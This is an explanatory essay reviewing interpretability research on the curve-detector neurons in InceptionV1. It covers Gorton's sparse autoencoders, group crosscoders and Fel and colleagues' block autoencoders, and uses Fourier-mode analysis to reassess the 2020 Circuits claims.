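A layer with 480 neurons has room for only 480 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles, a fact about geometry that Olah and colleagues mention in a footnote. A network that can tolerate a little interference can therefore use superposition to store many more features than it has neurons.

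A neuron may have a second meaning that its label leaves out. The June 2020 study guarded against this error for 3b:379 by sampling photographs from the whole range of activations. Labels can also miss a feature that has no neuron of its own, and this less familiar error is harder to notice. All seven arguments for the curve detectors start by choosing a neuron, so none of them can reveal such a feature.

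The gaps that the 2020 study found between the ten curve neurons could be at orientations that the layer represents with a combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has one neuron for arcs at 60 degrees and another for arcs at 120 degrees, and an arc at 90 degrees sets both to 0.7. The optimized images and top photographs will show arcs at 60 and 120 degrees, and a tuning plot will show a gap at 90. But a later neuron with a weight of 1 from each of the two and a bias of −1.1 outputs 0.3 for the arc at 90 degrees. It outputs 0 for an arc at 60 or 120 degrees, where one input is 1.0 and the other is 0.

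### A dictionary for the curve layer

Gorton tested this by training sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, including mixed3b. An autoencoder approximates the list of activations *x* at one position in the image as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ,

where each *d*ᵢ is a learned direction, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the directions to make the approximation accurate while keeping the activations few and small. If each direction has length 1, the quantity to minimize is

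‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*),

where x̂ is the approximation and λ, the L1 coefficient, sets the price of activity.

For mixed3b, Gorton used only the 5 by 5 branch, which holds the curve neurons, and gave the autoencoder 768 features, eight times the branch's 96 neurons. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favoring those where the network was strongly active, since most positions show background and activate the network only weakly. To label the features, Gorton drew photographs from ten equal intervals of each feature's activation range, citing the BERT study's warning about top examples.

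Lucent, a widely used software library for feature visualization, includes a copy of InceptionV1 converted from TensorFlow to PyTorch. Gorton compared this copy with the original and found small differences in local response normalization, a step that scales each activation down according to the activity of other channels at the same position. The step comes early in the network, so an error there affects every later layer, and Gorton reports that the differences significantly changed the model's behaviour. She corrected the copy for her own study and submitted the fix to Lucent. Anyone who used the uncorrected version was studying a slightly different network from the one in the Circuits thread.

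### Missing curves and a double curve

Gorton reused the thread's drawn curves and radial tuning plots, so the results are easy to compare with those of June 2020. Some learned features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to several of the orientations that none of those neurons covered.

The autoencoder also split some neurons into multiple features. Neuron 3b:376, which responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side, appears to combine a general boundary feature with a fur-specific one of the same orientation. Neuron 3b:359, one of the "double curve" neurons, split mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both.

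Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher L1 coefficients. As the coefficient increased, the maximum activation of the double feature decreased and the maximum activations of the two single-curve features increased.

A small example shows why the penalty has this effect. Suppose one curve sets the double neuron and a neuron P to 1, and the other curve sets the double neuron and a neuron Q to 1. An autoencoder that gives each neuron its own direction represents either curve with two active features, whose activities sum to 2. An autoencoder that gives each curve its own direction, halfway between the double neuron and P or Q, needs only one feature with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, and the difference in loss grows with λ.

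Gorton's result is expected if 3b:359 mixes two curve features. But the penalty favors this kind of split regardless of how later layers use the neuron, so the trend is weaker evidence of mixing than it looks.

Gorton published the study as a workshop paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, and called it a very early report. She thought the examples reflected a general trend but did not aim to show this systematically. The study uses drawn curves, photographs and optimized images, so it applies the first three of the seven arguments to features instead of neurons. It doesn't examine the weights that build the new curve features or the neurons that use them.

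Gorton's appendix also describes an autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b. Its results suggested that many features are spread across the layer's branches, contrary to the paper's assumption that each stays within one. Some features had almost none of their positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch, and even the feature most concentrated there had only about 80%. Curve features were among the most concentrated, which agrees with the thread's article on branches, but some of the layer's information about curves is in neurons outside the curve family.

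In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended the work to mixed4a through mixed4e, where polysemantic neurons are more common, and trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers. The examples include features for animals facing left or right, which recall the Circuits thread's account of dog heads. They illustrate a trend and are not a full catalogue, and they don't include the cat-and-car neuron.

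### How many curve detectors are there?

If learned features can fill the gaps between ten neurons, it is unclear how many curve features the layer has. The autoencoder can't be used to count them, because orientation is continuous.

Suppose a layer represents orientation as a circle and the autoencoder may use only one direction at a time. With *n* evenly spaced directions, the worst error is sin(180°/*n*) times the circle's radius. That is 0.71 of the radius for four directions, 0.31 for ten and 0.10 for thirty. Every added direction reduces the error, so an autoencoder with spare features will keep dividing the circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), which Gorton co-wrote, shows this in experiments on a toy circle. Autoencoders lowered their total loss slightly by covering the circle with more features, each of which fired less often.

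*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes, using artificial data built from known curved shapes. An autoencoder may capture a shape, with a small group of directions spanning the space it occupies. It may shatter the shape into regions, each with its own directions. Or it may dilute the shape over many overlapping directions, with no small group representing it. Capture was best when about four features were allowed to be active, and worse with more or fewer. The structure could sometimes be recovered even when capture had failed, but this required working out which directions belonged together.

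The new curve features are good evidence that the layer carries information about the orientations in the gaps. They don't reliably indicate how many more detectors it contains, because a larger autoencoder might well have found more features.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) took a step towards measuring the curve detector family as a whole. The method rotates each photograph to 16 angles, 22.5 degrees apart, and mirrors each result, making 32 versions. It then trains an autoencoder to predict the activations for all 32 from those for the original alone. Each learned feature therefore includes a record of how it looks after every rotation and reflection, and two features are treated as related if some rotation or reflection turns one record into the other.

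The records for curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while the record for a line feature matched after half a turn. The 2020 group had tested this distinction between arcs and lines with rotated photographs, and here it emerged without any drawn curves. The features also formed clusters that largely agreed with the families the thread had named by eye, and these clusters were more distinct than those from an ordinary autoencoder. One cluster ran gradually from corners to rounded dents, which suggests that the boundaries between some families are also gradual.

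### One block for every orientation

Fel and colleagues (2026), most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, started from the fact that orientation is continuous. The group includes Nick Cammarata, first author of the June 2020 article. Their block autoencoders limit how many blocks can be active at once but let each active block use all its directions freely. The strength of a block's response indicates whether a curve is present, and the response's position within the block indicates which curve it is.

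They attribute the earlier results to a poorly chosen sparsity penalty. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is penalized for each active direction, and representing a curved shape faithfully takes several at once. It can lower the penalty by using one direction for each small region of the shape. They conclude that the many separate curve features come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

They gave each block 16 directions and plotted responses to drawn curves, as in 2020. Each neuron and each of Gorton's features responded to a narrow range of orientations. A single block responded to all orientations and reconstructed the whole set of curve activations as one connected shape.

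To see how the block represents orientation, they turned the drawn curve through a full circle and recorded the block's response *m*(θ) at each angle θ. Because 360 degrees brings the curve back to its start, the response traces a closed loop. Any closed loop can be written as a sum of simpler ones, called Fourier modes. In the ideal case where each is a perfect circle in its own plane,

*m*(θ) = constant + Σ *A*_ω (cos(ωθ) *u*_ω + sin(ωθ) *v*_ω),

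where *u*_ω and *v*_ω are two perpendicular directions, *A*_ω is the circle's radius, and ω counts how many times the point goes round while the curve turns once. The first three modes carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% together.

Take a curve at 40 degrees, the opposite curve at 220 degrees, and a third at 160 degrees, which is a third of a turn from the first. Each mode multiplies the angle by ω and drops any complete turns:

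| Curve | Position in mode 1 | Position in mode 2 | Position in mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 40° | 80° | 120° |
| 220° | 220° | 80° | 300° |
| 160° | 160° | 320° | 120° |

Mode 1 distinguishes all three. Mode 2 gives opposite curves the same position, so it records orientation but not which way the curve bulges. Mode 3 gives the same position to curves that differ by a third of a turn.

The higher modes sharpen the response. A neuron that used only mode 1 would respond as cos θ, where θ is the angle from its preferred orientation, and would still give half its maximum at 60 degrees. A neuron that adds the three modes equally responds as cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ, which is 3 at its preferred orientation and −1 at 60 degrees, where the ReLU sets it to zero. A narrowly tuned curve neuron can therefore compute its value from a shape that covers every orientation.

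Fel and colleagues also suggest that the curve neurons described in the thread whose responses repeat after half a turn read from mode 2. If the two orientations of 3b:359 are roughly opposite, this could be another explanation for its double curve. Gorton's penalty would then have split a neuron that reads one variable coarsely, rather than one that mixes two features.

### What the null baseline excludes

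A sum of Fourier modes can describe any loop, including a noisy one, so power in the higher modes might mean nothing. Fel and colleagues tested this by feeding two artificial inputs through the same trained block. One contained only mode 1, and the other was mode 1 plus random noise with as much energy as the real responses had outside mode 1. The last row below, which is not from their paper, gives the result for an invented family of separate detectors, each with a bell-shaped tuning curve whose standard deviation is 20 degrees.

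| Share of variance (%) | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to drawn curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Response of the curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Artificial input, mode 1 only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Artificial input, mode 1 and noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Invented family of separate detectors | 43.4 | 30.1 | 16.4 | 7.0 |

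The baseline convincingly rules out noise and the block itself as sources of the higher modes. They come from the network, whose raw response contains even more of them than the block's response does.

The invented row shows a limit of the test. For detectors with bell-shaped tuning of standard deviation σ, in radians, the variance in mode ω is proportional to exp(−ω²σ²), wherever the detectors are on the circle. A family of ordinary overlapping detectors therefore produces almost the same shares of variance as the network. The modes are real, but they don't show that the network uses one continuous shape instead of a row of separate detectors, because both descriptions predict them.

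The size of the block raises a similar doubt. Its sixteen directions are enough to hold all ten curve neurons of mixed3b, so it isn't surprising that one block can respond to every orientation. In the block's favour, training on photographs grouped the whole family without any instruction to do so, and three modes, which need six dimensions, account for most of the response.

The result is also not an independent check on the 2020 study, because Fel and colleagues chose the curve neurons as a "known ground truth" for validating their method and interpreted the block with the 2020 stimuli. They call the curve manifold previously undiscovered, although Gorton had pointed to her own evidence for one in 2024.

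### The four claims again

Cammarata and colleagues claimed causality, generality, purity and a family that covers every orientation. The claim that curves cause these neurons to fire stands. Gorton, working outside the original group on a corrected copy of the network, plotted the neurons' responses to drawn curves again and found the same preferences and gaps. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the same test to curve features in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them. For each angle, its method keeps only the highest response over all patches and curvatures, so it can confirm a preferred orientation but can't show whether a feature responds to many radii or only one.

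The evidence on how general the curve detectors are has not advanced since 2020. The new studies vary orientation and, in Gorton's case, radius, but they don't revisit colour and texture, or the sudden drops in response that the original group called fragile.

The claim that curve neurons are pure needs revision, more because of what "pure" measures than because of any new second trigger. Olah and colleagues defined a pure feature as one that responds to a single underlying variable. The autoencoder found close counterparts of the clean curve neurons, which supports the original reading of them. But a neuron can be pure and still hold only part of a feature, as the weight outside the 5 by 5 branch shows. If the variable is orientation itself, even a double curve neuron responds to only one variable, so it shouldn't be called polysemantic like a neuron that responds to cats and cars.

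The claim that curve detectors form a family changes most. There is now better evidence that the family covers the range of orientations, since the layer as a whole represents orientations that the ten neurons miss, but not that it consists of one detector for each orientation. "Zoom In" had proposed that features correspond to directions, and the curve family was the main example. The ten neurons now seem to sample a continuous variable at uneven intervals, and neither their number nor their positions on the circle seem basic to how the layer represents curves.

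It is less clear whether the continuous shape should replace the separate detectors as the basic unit. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah argued that any multidimensional feature can probably also be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, but that the multidimensional description is more natural when there is continuity. His example was a model that represents midnight on Tuesday as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. Curves meet that condition, because orientations between two neurons' preferences have their own places on the loop. Olah also thought that the "features are directions" slogan conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they add up and scale linearly. He considered the second much more important and expected most existing work to remain valid without the first. The arcs that the thread found in the weights would remain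 valid, since each still correctly describes what one neuron reads.

It is still unclear whether the network treats the block as a unit. Fel and colleagues describe their analysis of InceptionV1 as purely statistical. They intervened only in an image generator, where moving within a block for pretzels changed the pretzel in the picture. One could run the same experiment on curves by moving the block's response from 40 to 80 degrees without changing the photograph, then checking whether the circle and spiral neurons in the next layer respond as though the curve had turned.
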